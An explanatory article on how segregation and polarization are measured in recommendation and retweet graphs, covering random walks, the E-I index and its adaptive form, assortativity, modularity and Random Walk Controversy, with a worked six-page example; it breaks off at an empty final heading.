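# Filter bubbles and echo chambers: how segregation and structural bias in recommendation graphs are measured

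## Recommendation graphs, groups and random walks

A filter bubble is online content that personalization has narrowed to suit one person. An echo chamber is a setting where people hear mostly from others who already agree with them. Both terms entered public debate as warnings about politics, and computer scientists have since tried to measure them. Many start from a recommendation graph, a network whose nodes are videos, web pages, products or people, and whose links are the suggestions a site shows its visitors. They divide the nodes into groups, such as left-wing and right-wing pages, and measure how hard it is to travel from one group to another.

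Eli Pariser, a former executive director of the advocacy group MoveOn.org, popularised the term "filter bubble" in a 2011 book of that name. In The Marginalian's interview *The Filter Bubble* (2011), from the day the book came out, Pariser described the bubble as the "personal universe of information that you live in online". Filters at companies such as Facebook, Google and Yahoo build it, mostly out of users' sight. Pariser objected that what people are likely to click on differs from what they need to know.

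The legal scholar Cass Sunstein put more weight on choice. In *Fragmentation and Cybercascades*, an excerpt from the 2001 book *Republic.com*, Sunstein wrote that too many people hear "louder echoes of their own voices". Sunstein's main worry was group polarization, the tendency of like-minded people to end up with a more extreme version of the view they started with. This happens partly because they hear a lopsided pool of arguments and partly because they want others in the group to think well of them. In a 2017 interview on the Harvard Law School website, Sunstein did not think people had become more cut off from diverse views, since plenty of diversity is available, but said that many like to isolate themselves from it. Sunstein (2017), in *A prison of our own design*, also wrote that social media companies can sort people into like-minded groups ever more efficiently.

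Whether filters or readers' own choices do the sorting, opposing material still exists, but readers don't reach it. *RePBublik* (Haddadan, Menghini and colleagues, 2021) makes this point about hyperlinks. Readers can click only on the links that an editor put on the page, so diverse information can be available but hard to reach by browsing. This suggests measuring how easily a person who starts from one group's content can get to the other's. Sunstein had already used roughly this kind of evidence. According to Salon (2007), he cited a survey of 1,400 political blogs in which 91 percent of links went to like-minded sites. One of the remedies in *Republic.com*, according to Nieman Reports' *Dangers Lie Beneath the Promise of the Internet*, was for government to make sites link to opposing views.

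### Segregation, polarization and variety

People use "echo chamber" loosely for at least three conditions. Segregation means few routes lead from one group to the other. Polarization of opinion means people hold opposed views. Lack of variety means one person's feed contains mostly similar items.

Separation between groups, hostility between them and a lack of variety in what people see often occur together, but they need not. Chess videos and knitting videos may have hardly any links between them, even though their viewers are not hostile to each other. Two hostile political camps may link to each other constantly to rebut each other. A reader who sees only left-wing pages may see twenty pages on different subjects or twenty on the same story.

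In a simulated social network of 500 users, Zhao, Sasahara and Chen (2026, *Segregation Before Polarization*) measure segregation by the share of follow links that join users with similar opinions, polarization by the distances between the opinions of all pairs of users, and the sameness of a user's surroundings by the same distances among linked pairs only. A user's surroundings can be completely uniform while the network is only partly segregated, and a segregated network need not contain extreme disagreement. When the simulated recommender favoured posts close to a user's own opinion, the network split into clusters before opinions moved apart. When it favoured accounts that shared many contacts with the user, opinions more often moved apart first.

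A measure computed on a recommendation graph captures only segregation. It uses the links and the group labels, which somebody assigns by hand or by inference, and these do not show how strongly anyone holds a view or what one person's feed contained yesterday. The literature does not always observe this limit. In *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks*, a survey of the computational work, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe filter bubbles mainly in terms of the content that reaches a user and echo chambers mainly in terms of dense ties among like-minded users. They also report that the field has no agreed definition of an echo chamber, and that findings about whether echo chambers exist depend strongly on what each researcher chose to measure.

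### What the nodes and links stand for

Item-to-item graphs link pieces of content, such as a video to the next video, a product to similar products, or a web page to the pages it cites. Coupette, Neumann and Gionis used YouTube graphs of up to 150,572 videos and news graphs of up to 93,455 articles in *Reducing Exposure to Harmful Content via Graph Rewiring* (2023). Researchers sometimes construct such graphs instead of directly recording what a site displayed. For YouTube, Coupette and colleagues took "Up Next" recommendations that other researchers had collected, used them to estimate how relevant each video was to the others, and linked every video to those that scored highest. For news, they linked each article to the articles with the most similar text.

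User-to-user graphs join people who follow or retweet one another, but conventions differ on the direction of the links. Zhao and colleagues draw a link from the follower to the account followed, so tracing the links shows what a reader can get to. Wang and colleagues draw it from the account whose posts are visible to the person who sees them, which shows where a post can spread. Many models of social networks let a user's opinion shift with exposure, whereas Haddadan and colleagues, working with graphs of content, treat a page's opinion as fixed because it depends on what the page contains.

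Blog data fall between the two kinds, because a blog is both a page that readers browse and a person or small team choosing whom to cite. Adamic and Glance (2005), in *The Political Blogosphere and the 2004 U.S. Election*, studied how often 40 leading liberal and conservative blogs referred to one another in the two months before the vote.

User-to-item graphs link each person to the posts in their feed. In *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure*, Morini, Pansanella and colleagues (2026) simulated a platform of this kind, in which 1,000 users received feeds of up to twelve posts. The posts have no outgoing links, so to follow a path of several steps, an analyst has to add links from posts back to users or convert the data into an item-to-item graph. The familiar "people who liked X also liked Y" is such a conversion, linking two items when enough users chose both.

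### Fixed lists, uneven popularity

A node's out-degree is the number of links that leave it, and its in-degree is the number that arrive. Screen space largely determines the out-degree in a recommendation graph. Coupette and colleagues estimate that a typical screen shows about five recommendations. Lamprecht, Strohmaier and Helic (2015), in *Improving Reachability and Navigability in Recommender Systems*, counted five to eight on Amazon, twelve on YouTube and six on the film site IMDb. If every node has d outgoing links, the average in-degree is also d, since every link that leaves one node arrives at another.

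Any number of pages can recommend the same video, but the average number of incoming links per video is fixed, so each link to a popular video leaves one fewer for the others. *Defending a Music Recommender Against Hubness-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) describes a recommender that lists the five nearest neighbours of each song. The average song therefore appears on five lists, but over a third of the songs appear on none, so the rest appear on more than 7.5 lists on average. Songs that appear on 25 or more lists count as hubs.

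Cano, Celma and colleagues, in *The Topology of Music Recommendation Networks*, found the same imbalance in real recommendations between musicians. On the portal MSN Entertainment, which linked 51,616 artists, no artist had more than twelve outgoing links and most had about six. The share of artists with k incoming links followed a power law, falling roughly as k to the power −2.4, so doubling k cut the share to about a fifth. This decline is slow enough for a few artists to have very many incoming links. Amazon's network had a similar distribution of incoming links, but some of its artists had more than 100 outgoing links, so short recommendation lists are a common design choice rather than a necessity.

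Cano and colleagues attribute the hubs to popularity. MSN and Amazon derived their links from ratings and purchases, where famous artists appear more often. At AllMusicGuide, where an editorial team supervised the links, the in-degree distribution fell off exponentially, which rules out the very largest hubs. Two further datasets support this explanation. A network of artists who appeared together in users' playlists followed the power law, and a network built by asking people to pick the most similar artist from a list of ten had the exponential shape. Popularity cannot be the only cause, since nearest-neighbour lists also produced hubs in the 2022 study.

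The ranking method matters as much as the length of the list. Morini and colleagues simulated feeds of the same length under different ranking methods. Ranking posts by popularity across the whole platform concentrated exposure on a few posts and creators, while collaborative filtering, which recommends what users with similar histories liked, kept nearly all active posts and every creator in circulation. Coupette and colleagues also found very uneven in-degrees in both of their datasets, but the news graphs were about a tenth as skewed as the YouTube graphs.

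### A six-page example

The quantities can be calculated by hand for a small example graph with three red pages (r1, r2 and r3) and three blue pages (b1, b2 and b3). Every page has two outgoing links, and a reader follows each with probability 1/2.

| Page | Links to | Receives links from | In-degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | r2, r3 | r2, r3, b1, b2 | 4 |
| r2 | r1, r3 | r1 | 1 |
| r3 | r1, b1 | r1, r2 | 2 |
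| b1 | b2, r1 | r3, b2, b3 | 3 |
| b2 | b1, r1 | b1, b3 | 2 |
| b3 | b1, b2 | none | 0 |

Every page has the same out-degree, but the in-degrees differ. Page r1 receives four of the twelve links and b3 receives none, so a reader who starts on another page cannot browse to b3. Only one link leads from red to blue, from r3 to b1, while two lead from blue to red, both to r1.

### Random walks

How easily a reader reaches the other camp depends on where the crossing links are as well as how many there are. If every blog in Sunstein's survey kept exactly 91 percent of its links within its own camp, a reader clicking links at random would have a 9 percent chance of crossing with each click and would need about eleven clicks on average (1 divided by 0.09). If the overall share were still 91 percent but the crossing links were all on a small set of blogs that few others linked to, most readers would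 need far more clicks.

A random walk is a path that starts at some node and at each step follows one outgoing link, chosen by fixed probabilities. The transition probability p(v, w) is the chance that a walk now at v goes next to w. In the example, p(r3, b1) = 1/2. The probability is zero where v has no link to w, and the probabilities out of each node add up to 1. The choice depends only on the current node, not on the route taken to reach it. The probabilities need not be equal. Coupette and colleagues also tried a version with five links in which the most likely link took 35 percent of the clicks and the least likely took 5 percent. Random walks are a common model of browsing, though they may not match real browsing well.

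The hitting time of a set of nodes S from a node v is the expected number of steps before a walk from v first reaches S. Write it h(v). If v is already in S, then h(v) = 0. Otherwise the walk takes one step and carries on from wherever it lands, which gives

h(v) = 1 + Σ p(v, w) · h(w),

where the sum runs over the nodes w that v links to. With the blue pages as S, the three red pages give three equations:

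h(r1) = 1 + ½h(r2) + ½h(r3)

h(r2) = 1 + ½h(r1) + ½h(r3)

h(r3) = 1 + ½h(r1)

The link to b1 adds nothing to the last equation, because a walk that reaches b1 has reached blue. The first two equations give h(r1) = h(r2), so h(r1) = 2 + h(r3). Substituting this into the last equation gives h(r3) = 4, so h(r1) = h(r2) = 6. In the other direction, a walk needs on average 2 steps to reach red from b1 or b2, and 3 from b3. Hitting time therefore depends on direction, and here a walk takes on average three times as many steps to reach blue from r1 as to reach red from b1.

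Walks from r3 take 4 clicks on average to reach blue, but this average hides a wide spread. Half of them reach blue on the first click, while the other half go back to r1 and need 6 more clicks on average.

The hitting time is infinite when no route exists, as from r1 to b3. Missing routes are not rare in larger graphs. Lamprecht and colleagues built networks of 3,640 films and 3,640 books, and found that 20 to 40 percent of the items were outside the largest component, the biggest set of items that can all reach one another. A walk can travel between an outside item and this component in at most one direction.

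The stationary distribution describes a walk that never stops. It gives each node v the share of time π(v) that an endless walk spends there. These shares add up to 1 and satisfy

π(v) = Σ π(u) · p(u, v),

where the sum runs over the nodes u that link to v. In words, the time spent at a page equals the time that flows into it from other pages. In the example, r2 gets half of r1's share, r3 gets half of r1's and half of r2's, and so on around the graph. The solution is 1/3 for r1, 1/6 for r2, 1/4 for r3, 1/6 for b1, 1/12 for b2 and 0 for b3. Half of the pages are red, but an endless walk spends three quarters of its time on red pages, wherever it starts.

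A page's share does not depend only on its in-degree. Page b1 receives three links and r2 only one, yet both have a share of 1/6. The link into r2 comes from r1, the page with the largest share, while one of the links into b1 comes from b3, which has a share of 0.

Some graphs contain closed corners that a walk can enter and never leave, and then the long-run shares can depend on where the walk began. PageRank, a measure of the importance of web pages, avoids this with random jumps. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (2026), a study of a library of formal mathematics, gives the usual definition: at each step the walk follows a link with probability α, typically 0.85, and otherwise jumps to a node picked uniformly at random from all N. The PageRank of v is its share of time in that walk,

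PR(v) = (1 − α)/N + α · Σ PR(u)/d(u),

where d(u) is the out-degree of u and the sum again runs over the nodes that link to v. Page b3 now has a share of 0.15/6, or 2.5 percent, all of it from jumps.

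## Indices that count links within and between groups

In the survey that Sunstein cited, 91 percent of links from political blogs went to like-minded sites. How high that is depends on how many links would stay within a camp by chance. If the two camps had the same number of blogs and every blog chose its links at random, about half would. If one camp had nine times as many blogs as the other, 82 percent would, so 91 percent would be much less striking.

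Four common indices use the number of links inside each group and the number between groups. They differ mainly in their baseline, the level that counts as no segregation. The baseline often comes from a null model, which generates random graphs that keep some features of the observed graph, such as its size, but have no built-in group structure. Bojanowski and Corten (2014) reviewed such indices in *Measuring Segregation in Social Networks*, listing properties that a segregation measure might have and checking which measures have them.

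### The E-I index

David Krackhardt and Robert Stern introduced the E-I index in a 1988 paper on informal networks in organizations. If E is the number of links between groups (external) and I the number within groups (internal), then

E-I = (E − I) / (E + I).

The index is −1 when every link stays within a group, +1 when every link crosses between groups, and 0 when exactly half cross. In the six-page example, 9 links stay within a group and 3 cross, so the index is (3 − 9)/12 = −0.5.

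Knapp's R function *ei_index* can also calculate this index for one group or one node. The index is −0.67 for red pages, which send one of their six links to blue, and −0.33 for blue pages, which send two of six to red. The overall figure of −0.5 does not show this difference.

In the original version, negative values mean segregation. Many later papers flip the sign to (I − E)/(I + E), so that positive means segregated, as *Polarization of Climate Politics Results from Partisan Sorting* (Chen, Salloum and colleagues, 2020) does in its extension of the index. *Separating Polarization from Noise* (Salloum, Chen and Kivelä, 2021) gives the index a range of −1 to 1 but prints the formula as crossing links divided by internal links, which can't be negative and has no upper limit. The six-page graph therefore scores −0.5, 0.5 or 0.33, depending on the formula. Readers can seldom check the code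 to see which one a paper used. In *netseg*, a software package for these indices, Bal and Bojanowski (2026) found about 8,000 works on networks and polarization from 2010 to 2026, and fewer than 2 percent had a link to a code repository in their records.

### Unequal groups

The E-I index has a fixed baseline of one half, whatever the sizes of the groups. Suppose a share p of the nodes are red, and each link joins two nodes picked at random. Both are red with probability p², both are blue with probability (1 − p)², and the link crosses with probability 2p(1 − p). On average, the flipped index is then

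p² + (1 − p)² − 2p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)².

When links ignore group, the index is zero only if the groups are equal in size. With a 70/30 split it is 0.16. With a 90/10 split, 82 percent of links fall within groups and 18 percent cross, so the index is 0.64. An unsegregated graph can therefore score higher than the six-page graph, where pages link disproportionately to their own colour.

Preti, Riondato and colleagues (2026), in *DSP*, confirmed this by simulation. They generated 1,000 random graphs of 10,000 nodes for each setting and assigned the colours at random. The flipped index averaged 0.16 for 70/30 splits and 0.64 for 90/10 splits, whether nodes had three, six or nine links on average, so collecting more links does not remove the error.

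Chen and colleagues point out that the index can even have the wrong sign. In a 90/10 split where a red-blue pair is twice as likely to be linked as a pair of the same colour, there are 36 links between groups for every 82 within them. The flipped index is then (82 − 36)/118, or 0.39, and its positive sign wrongly indicates a preference for links within groups.

Unequal group sizes distort the E-I index less as real segregation grows. Salloum and colleagues generated graphs in which each node had on average 4.5 links inside its own group and far less than one link to the other group. As the smaller group went from half of the nodes to a tenth, the E-I index moved by only a few percentage points, since almost no links crossed between the groups at any size. Group size matters most in weakly segregated graphs, where researchers most need the index to separate a real pattern from chance.

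### The adaptive E-I index

Chen and colleagues replaced the counts with densities. The density of links from one group to another, or within one group, is the number of links present divided by the number that could exist. If D(R,R) is the density within red, D(R,B) the density from red to blue, and so on, the adaptive index is

[D(R,R) + D(B,B) − D(R,B) − D(B,R)] / [D(R,R) + D(B,B) + D(R,B) + D(B,R)].

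Positive values mean segregation. The baseline is a graph in which every pair of nodes is equally likely to be linked, so the index averages zero in random graphs no matter how much the groups differ in size. Simulations by Preti and colleagues also showed this.

In the six-page graph, three red pages could have 3 × 2 = 6 links among themselves and have 5. Blue pages have 4 of a possible 6. There are 3 × 3 = 9 possible links from red to blue, of which 1 exists, and 9 from blue to red, of which 2 exist. The index is

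(5/6 + 4/6 − 1/9 − 2/9) / (5/6 + 4/6 + 1/9 + 2/9) = 7/11,

or about 0.64. (It is a coincidence that the flipped index has the same value in a random 90/10 graph.)

When the groups have the same size, the adaptive index is only approximately equal to the flipped index, although Chen and colleagues say the two are equal. Here, with two groups of three, the adaptive index is 0.64 and the flipped index is 0.5. They differ because pages do not link to themselves, so each group has six possible internal links but nine possible links to the other group. The difference shrinks quickly as groups grow. netseg's *Network Segregation and Homophily*, a guide to the R version of the package, uses a class of 13 boys and 13 girls who named the classmates they liked to play with. Of their 88 choices, 81 were within the same sex, which gives a flipped index of 0.84 and an adaptive index of 0.85.

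Chen and colleagues applied the adaptive index to Twitter during the 2019 Finnish elections. For each topic, they built a network that linked users when one had retweeted the other. Scores for the most common hashtags centred on about 0.83. Parties and immigration were among the more divided topics, but climate was not particularly divided. The ranking of topics is more informative than the scores themselves, because an algorithm chose the two groups to minimise the links between them.

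The adaptive index corrects for how many members a group has, but not for how active they are. Suppose the two groups are equal in size, red users have nine times as many retweet links as blue users, and links connect users at random in proportion to their activity. Then 81 percent of links are red-red, 1 percent are blue-blue and 18 percent are mixed, so the adaptive index is 0.64 even though users have no preference for their own side. Recommendation graphs with lists of fixed length avoid this problem. If every page has the same number of outgoing links and links to others in proportion to their popularity, the index is close to zero even when one group is far more popular than the other.

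### Assortativity and modularity

Newman (2003), in *Mixing patterns in networks*, built an index that accounts for both size and activity. Let e(i, j) be the fraction of all links that go from group i to group j, a(i) the fraction that start in group i, and b(i) the fraction that arrive there. If the links ignored the groups, a fraction a(i) · b(i) would both start and end in group i. The assortativity coefficient is

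r = [Σ e(i, i) − Σ a(i) · b(i)] / [1 − Σ a(i) · b(i)],

where the sums run over the groups. The top line is the share of links within groups minus the share expected by chance. The bottom line is the largest value that this difference could have. The coefficient is 0 for random mixing and 1 when no link crosses.

In the six-page graph, half of the links start at red pages, and 7 of the 12 arrive at red pages. The share expected within groups by chance is ½ × 7/12 + ½ × 5/12 = ½. The observed share is 9/12, so the assortativity is r = (0.75 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.5. This equals the flipped E-I index because the expected share is one half. The two differ for unequal groups. If the blogs in Sunstein's survey formed two equal camps that sent and received links in proportion to their size, a within-group share of 91 percent would give an assortativity of 0.82. With a 90/10 split, the assortativity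 would be (0.91 − 0.82)/0.18 = 0.5. The flipped E-I index would be 0.82 in both cases.

Negative values are harder to interpret because the lowest possible value is not always −1. In a graph of fixed-length lists where 90 percent of pages are red and every link crosses between groups, red pages send 90 percent of the links and receive 10 percent, so 18 percent of links would be expected to fall within groups by chance. The coefficient is −0.18/0.82, or −0.22, even though no links stay within a group. Newman defends this by arguing that a randomly mixed graph is usually closer to one where every link crosses than to one where none does.

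Newman also showed how to estimate the uncertainty in r by removing each link in turn, recalculating r, adding up the squared changes and taking the square root. For data on the race of heterosexual partners in San Francisco in 1992, r was 0.621 with a standard deviation of 0.014, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The same procedure on the six-page graph gives a standard deviation of 0.28 around its value of 0.5, so its twelve links are too few to rule out random mixing.

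Modularity keeps the top line of Newman's formula and drops the bottom one. Researchers mostly apply it to graphs whose links have no direction, where a node's degree k is its number of links. In the form that Salloum and colleagues give, a graph with m links has modularity

Q = (1/2m) Σ [W(u, v) − k(u) · k(v)/2m],

where W(u, v) is 1 if u and v have a link and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over ordered pairs of nodes in the same group. The second term is roughly the number of links expected between u and v under the configuration model, a null model that keeps every node's degree and randomises everything else. Preti and colleagues describe the baseline as a random graph with equal chances for every pair, but the product of the two degrees fits the configuration model better.

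Modularity omits the denominator of assortativity, so its maximum depends on how link ends are divided among the groups. If two groups each hold half of all link ends, complete separation gives a modularity of 0.5. If one holds 90 percent, complete separation gives only 0.18. Two equal groups with an assortativity of 0.5 score higher, at 0.25, although they are only partly separated. A low modularity can therefore mean that a graph is well mixed or that one group holds few of the link ends.

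Adaptive E-I, assortativity and modularity already include a comparison with chance, so an analyst who also subtracts the average score of random graphs may correct for chance twice. Bal and Bojanowski's package tracks which indices have a built-in baseline and adjusts the comparison accordingly.

### Where the crossing links sit

All four indices add up links regardless of their position in the graph. In the six-page graph, r1 and b3 send no links to the other colour, so each has an individual E-I index of −1, although the hitting time of the other colour is twice as long from r1 as from b3. In a larger graph, a page one click from the border and a page ten clicks away would also both have an index of −1 if all their links stayed inside their group.

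Whole graphs can also have the same index values but different average numbers of steps to red. If b2 links to b3 instead of r1, and b3 links to r1 instead of b2, blue pages still have four links among themselves and two to red, so all four indices keep their values. But the average number of steps to red rises from 2 to 2.8 for b1 and from 2 to 3.6 for b2, and falls from 3 to 2.4 for b3.

Boundary polarization measures how often nodes on the border between two groups link to nodes away from it. Guerra, Meira Jr. and colleagues (2013) proposed it in *A Measure of Polarization on Social Media Networks Based on Community Boundaries* because networks without hostility can also divide into fairly modular communities. In Salloum and colleagues' version, a boundary node has at least one link to the other group and at least one to a member of its own group who has no links across. All other nodes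 are internal. The score is the average share of boundary nodes' links that go to internal nodes, minus 0.5, so it runs from −0.5 to 0.5. A high score means that boundary nodes link mostly to their own side. In the six-page graph, ignoring link direction, the boundary nodes r1, r3, b1 and b2 send between a quarter and a third of their links to internal nodes, so the score is −0.21. For Facebook friendships among graduate and undergraduate students, modularity was 0.24 but boundary polarization was −0.24. For liberal and conservative blogs, modularity was 0.48 and boundary polarization was 0.18. The score can mislead when groups differ in size. Rescaled to run from −1 to 1, it averaged 0.26 to 0.34 in Preti and colleagues' random graphs with a 90/10 split. It also treats all internal nodes alike, however far they are from the border.

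Betweenness controversy compares the betweenness of links that cross between two groups with that of all other links. A link's betweenness is the sum, over all pairs of nodes, of the share of shortest paths between them that pass over it. Suppose two groups of 50 nodes, each with links between all its members, are joined by a single link. All 2,500 pairs with one node in each group depend on that link, while no other link has a betweenness above 51. With many crossing links, the paths spread out and the crossing links have betweenness similar to the others. The score is 1 − e^(−d), where d is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, applied to the two sets of betweenness values. The score is near 0 when the distributions match and approaches 1 as they separate. But d grows whenever they differ, so crossing links with unusually low betweenness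 would also raise the score.

Simple counts still have practical advantages. According to Bal and Bojanowski, the time needed to compute the E-I index or assortativity grows in proportion to the number of nodes and links, while the time for random-walk scores also depends on the number and length of simulated walks. Anyone can check a published value using four link counts, plus the group sizes for the adaptive index. After correcting all scores for chance, Salloum and colleagues found that the two E-I indices were among the best at recognising polarized Twitter networks.

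Link counts also require no assumption about how people browse. A hitting time depends on how much more often readers click the first recommendation than the last, while the E-I index does not. This makes the index more stable, but it also gives a link between groups at the bottom of the list, which hardly anyone follows, as much weight as one at the top.

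## Random Walk Controversy

Random Walk Controversy (RWC) uses random walks that stop when they reach a popular user. The score is high when walks that start on one side of a debate mostly end at that side's own popular users. Unlike the E-I index, it also depends on where the links between the two sides are in the graph. Garimella, De Francisci Morales and colleagues designed RWC to separate heated topics on Twitter from harmless ones without any knowledge of the subject. They described it in *Quantifying Controversy on Social Media* (2015), presented it at a conference in 2016 and published a longer journal article in 2018.

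### How to calculate it

The calculation begins with a graph of endorsements. Each node is a user who posted about the topic, and two users are linked if at least two retweets passed between them, in either direction. A threshold of one retweet gave unreliable results. The METIS algorithm then splits the users into two large groups with as few links between them as possible. On each side, the k users with the most links count as influencers.

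Then the walks start. Toss a coin to choose a side, pick a random user there, and follow random links until the walk reaches an influencer on either side. After many walks (10,000 in the first version), sort them by the side where they ended and record the side where they began. P_RB is the share of walks ending at blue influencers that began on the red side, and P_RR, P_BB and P_BR follow the same pattern. The score is

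RWC = P_RR · P_BB − P_RB · P_BR.

Random Walk Controversy (RWC) uses two random walks, one that ended at a red influencer and one that ended at a blue influencer. It is the probability that each walk began on the side where it ended, minus the probability that each began on the opposite side.

The formula has a simpler form. Every walk that ended at a red influencer began on one side or the other, so P_RR + P_BR = 1. For the same reason, P_RB + P_BB = 1. Substituting these gives

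RWC = P_RR · P_BB − (1 − P_BB)(1 − P_RR) = P_RR + P_BB − 1.

Suppose 80 percent of the walks ending at red influencers began on the red side, and 70 percent of those ending at blue influencers began on the blue side. The long formula gives 0.8 × 0.7 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.5, and the short one gives 0.8 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.5. The score is 1 if no walk changes sides, 0 if where a walk ends is unrelated to where it began, and negative if walks change sides more often than they stay.

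The score depends only on the sum of P_RR and P_BB, so very different graphs can have the same score. Shares of 0.8 and 0.7 give 0.5, and so do shares of 0.9 and 0.6. If half of all walks start on each side, shares of 0.8 and 0.7 mean that 64 percent of red walks and 84 percent of blue walks end on their own side. With 0.9 and 0.6, these figures are 36 and 96 percent, so most red walks end at blue influencers.

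Salloum and colleagues and Wang and colleagues define the probabilities the other way round, with P_RB as the share of walks starting on the red side that end on the blue side. If a share s of red walks and a share t of blue walks stay on their own side, their score is s + t − 1, while the original is (s + t − 1) / (1 − (s − t)²). The two agree when s and t are equal. For the graph where 36 percent of red walks and 96 percent of blue walks stay, the original score is 0.5 and the reversed one is 0.32.

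In the six-page example, r1 and b1 have the most incoming links on their sides, so we use them as the influencers. A walk from r1 ends immediately on the red side. A walk from r3 goes to r1 or b1 with equal probability, so it ends on the red side with probability 1/2. A walk from r2 goes to r1 half of the time and to r3 the other half, so it ends on the red side with probability 3/4. The average over the three red pages is (1 + 1/2 + 3/4)/3 = 3/4. The blue pages also average 3/4, so the score is 0.75 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.5.

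The two sides are equal under RWC even though blue is much farther from r1 than red is from b1. Blue is harder to reach from r1 than from any other red page, but RWC stops every walk that arrives there.

Garimella and colleagues also gave a version that was up to 200 times faster to compute. In this version, a walk that reaches an influencer jumps back to a random user on its starting side and continues. The score compares the time that red and blue walks spend at each side's influencers. Its values had a correlation of 0.96 with those from simulated walks.

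### The original experiment

Garimella and colleagues chose 20 topics that trended on Twitter between February and June 2015. Ten were controversial, including India's ban on beef, the Baltimore riots, Netanyahu's speech to the US Congress and the British election debate, and the other ten, including Mother's Day, a *Jurassic World* film, the Nepal earthquake and National Kissing Day, were not. They defined each topic by a main hashtag and the 20 hashtags most similar to it, since opposing camps often use different hashtags. The retweet graphs had between 4,638 and 289,483 users.

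RWC has been compared with four other scores: betweenness, boundary, embedding and dipole. The embedding score uses a drawing of the graph on a plane, with linked users close together, and compares the average distance within sides with the average distance between them. The dipole score, from an earlier study of Venezuelan politics, fixes the best-connected 5 percent of each side at opinions of −1 and 1. It then gives everyone else the average opinion of their neighbours and measures how far apart the two sides end up.

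RWC separated the controversial topics from the others most cleanly. The betweenness and embedding scores of the two sets of topics partly overlapped, and the boundary and dipole scores hardly distinguished them on the retweet graphs. Assortativity and modularity also predicted controversy poorly. Graphs that linked users by shared hashtags or web addresses, instead of by retweets, did not produce clear sides.

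This is a small test. The researchers picked the topics and judged for themselves which were controversial, and they used eight of the 20 graphs while developing the scores. They therefore also tried seven networks from earlier studies, with these results:

| Network | Controversial in the earlier study? | RWC |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets about the 2010 US midterm elections | yes | 0.77 |
| Retweets about gun control | yes | 0.70 |
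| Retweets about two Brazilian football clubs | yes | 0.67 |
| US political blogs, 2004 | yes | 0.42 |
| Members of a karate club | yes | 0.11 |
| Facebook friends at a Brazilian university | no | 0.35 |
| Retweets about two New York sports teams | no | 0.34 |

The karate club has only 34 members, which may be too few for a score that depends on random walks. Researchers often treat the blogs that Adamic and Glance studied as a model case of polarization, yet these blogs score only 0.07 above the university friends. Garimella and colleagues suggest that the measures suit social media better than blogs, where adding a link takes more thought than retweeting.

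The scores also changed plausibly over time. On 56 daily retweet graphs about Venezuela in 2013, RWC fell on the day President Hugo Chávez's death was announced, when people in many countries shared the same news, and rose again as the election approached. Most of 924 trending hashtags from the summer of 2015 scored close to zero. RWC measures only how separate two groups of users are, so a high score does not mean that much is at stake. National Fried Chicken Day scored 0.393, because meat eaters argued with vegetarians, while a hashtag about the burning of black churches scored 0.332.

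A later attempt to repeat the main experiment failed. In *A Framework for Quantifying Controversy of Social Network Debates Using Attributed Networks*, Emamgholizadeh, Nourizade and colleagues (2020) ran the published code on the same 20 retweet graphs, except that they had to halve the Mother's Day graph because it was so large. Uncontroversial topics had five of the ten highest scores, including the top two. Controversial and uncontroversial topics both averaged 0.64. Their own method, which gives each walk a limited amount of energy, did no better on these graphs. It is unclear why the results differed from the original ones.

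Salloum and colleagues obtained a result between these two using 203 Twitter networks, including the original 20. They labelled the new networks as polarized or not by reading samples of tweets. When a polarized and a non-polarized network are picked at random, the polarized one has the higher RWC about two thirds of the time, compared with half by chance. RWC therefore carries some information about polarization, but one score is weak evidence of whether a network is polarized.

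### The adaptive version

RWC depends strongly on k, the number of influencers, and the original paper gives no rule for choosing it. Salloum and colleagues used ten per side in every network. Assuming equal sides, that is about 0.007 percent of a side in the Baltimore riots graph and about 0.4 percent in the National Kissing Day graph. Walks in the larger Baltimore graph take longer to reach an influencer and become less tied to their starting side, so in random graphs the score falls as the network grows.

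Salloum and colleagues introduced adaptive RWC, which makes the influencers a fixed share of each side. They used the best-connected 1 percent, which gives about 23 influencers per side for National Kissing Day and about 1,450 for Baltimore. On random graphs, the score no longer changes with graph size. On the 203 networks, adaptive RWC ranked a polarized network above a non-polarized one about three quarters of the time. This was the best result among the eight scores they tested, before any correction for chance.

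The adaptive version still depends on an arbitrary number, and researchers choose different values. Preti and colleagues used 10 percent of the network instead of 1 percent. Cinus, Minici and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of People Recommenders on Echo Chambers and Polarization*, took the top 5 percent by degree across the whole graph, so the two sides may have different numbers of influencers. The netseg package treats k as a total and by default splits it between the groups, so k = 10 means five influencers per side. Salloum and colleagues warn that scores computed with different settings are hard to compare.

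### What the score assumes

RWC treats people with many links as influential. Links in the retweet graph have no direction, so someone who retweets 500 accounts has the same degree as someone whom 500 accounts retweet. The faster version can follow the direction of endorsement, but directed walks often get stuck. In netseg's *Random Walk Controversy*, a guide to the package's version of the score, 8,154 of 10,000 directed walks on retweets from the 2010 midterm campaign ended too early to count. The remaining walks gave a score of 0.24, compared with the 0.77 that Garimella and colleagues found for the same campaign. The two calculations also used different groups and influencers, so direction may not explain the whole gap.

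The score also assumes that influence travels along links and that every link out of a node is equally likely to carry it. This is plausible for retweets, which usually signal agreement. It fits hyperlinks less well, since a blogger may link to an opponent to attack them. In a recommendation graph, a node with a high in-degree is a page the platform recommends often. RWC then measures whether users starting on each side reach their own side's most recommended pages before the other side's, even if nobody has endorsed those pages.

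*Reducing Controversy by Connecting Opposing Views* (2016), a follow-up by the team that introduced RWC, describes how to find the k new links that would lower a graph's RWC the most. A new link lowers the score whether or not anyone clicks it, so a lower score does not necessarily mean that anyone has seen more opposing views.

Because walks can travel far from their starting point, RWC detects changes that are missed by measures of a user's immediate surroundings. Cinus and colleagues simulated networks of 400 people and compared them with and without algorithms that suggest whom to follow. In networks without clear communities, suggestions based on personalized PageRank, a random walk that keeps returning to one user, raised RWC by about 0.13. The correlation between users' opinions and those of the people they followed changed by 0.08 at most. Suggestions based only on shared neighbours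 slightly lowered RWC. Cinus and colleagues think a walk-based recommender reaches further into a user's own community and so suggests more people from it.

Finally, RWC assumes there are two sides. METIS always returns two groups, even when a topic has three camps or none. Garimella and colleagues left topics with more than two sides for later work. netseg offers two extensions to more groups. One multiplies all the groups' probabilities of staying and subtracts the product of all the probabilities of crossing. The other compares each group with everyone else and averages the results. On one simulated graph with three groups, the two extensions gave 0.15 and 0.52, although their limits on walk length also differed.

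### Walks that start where they end

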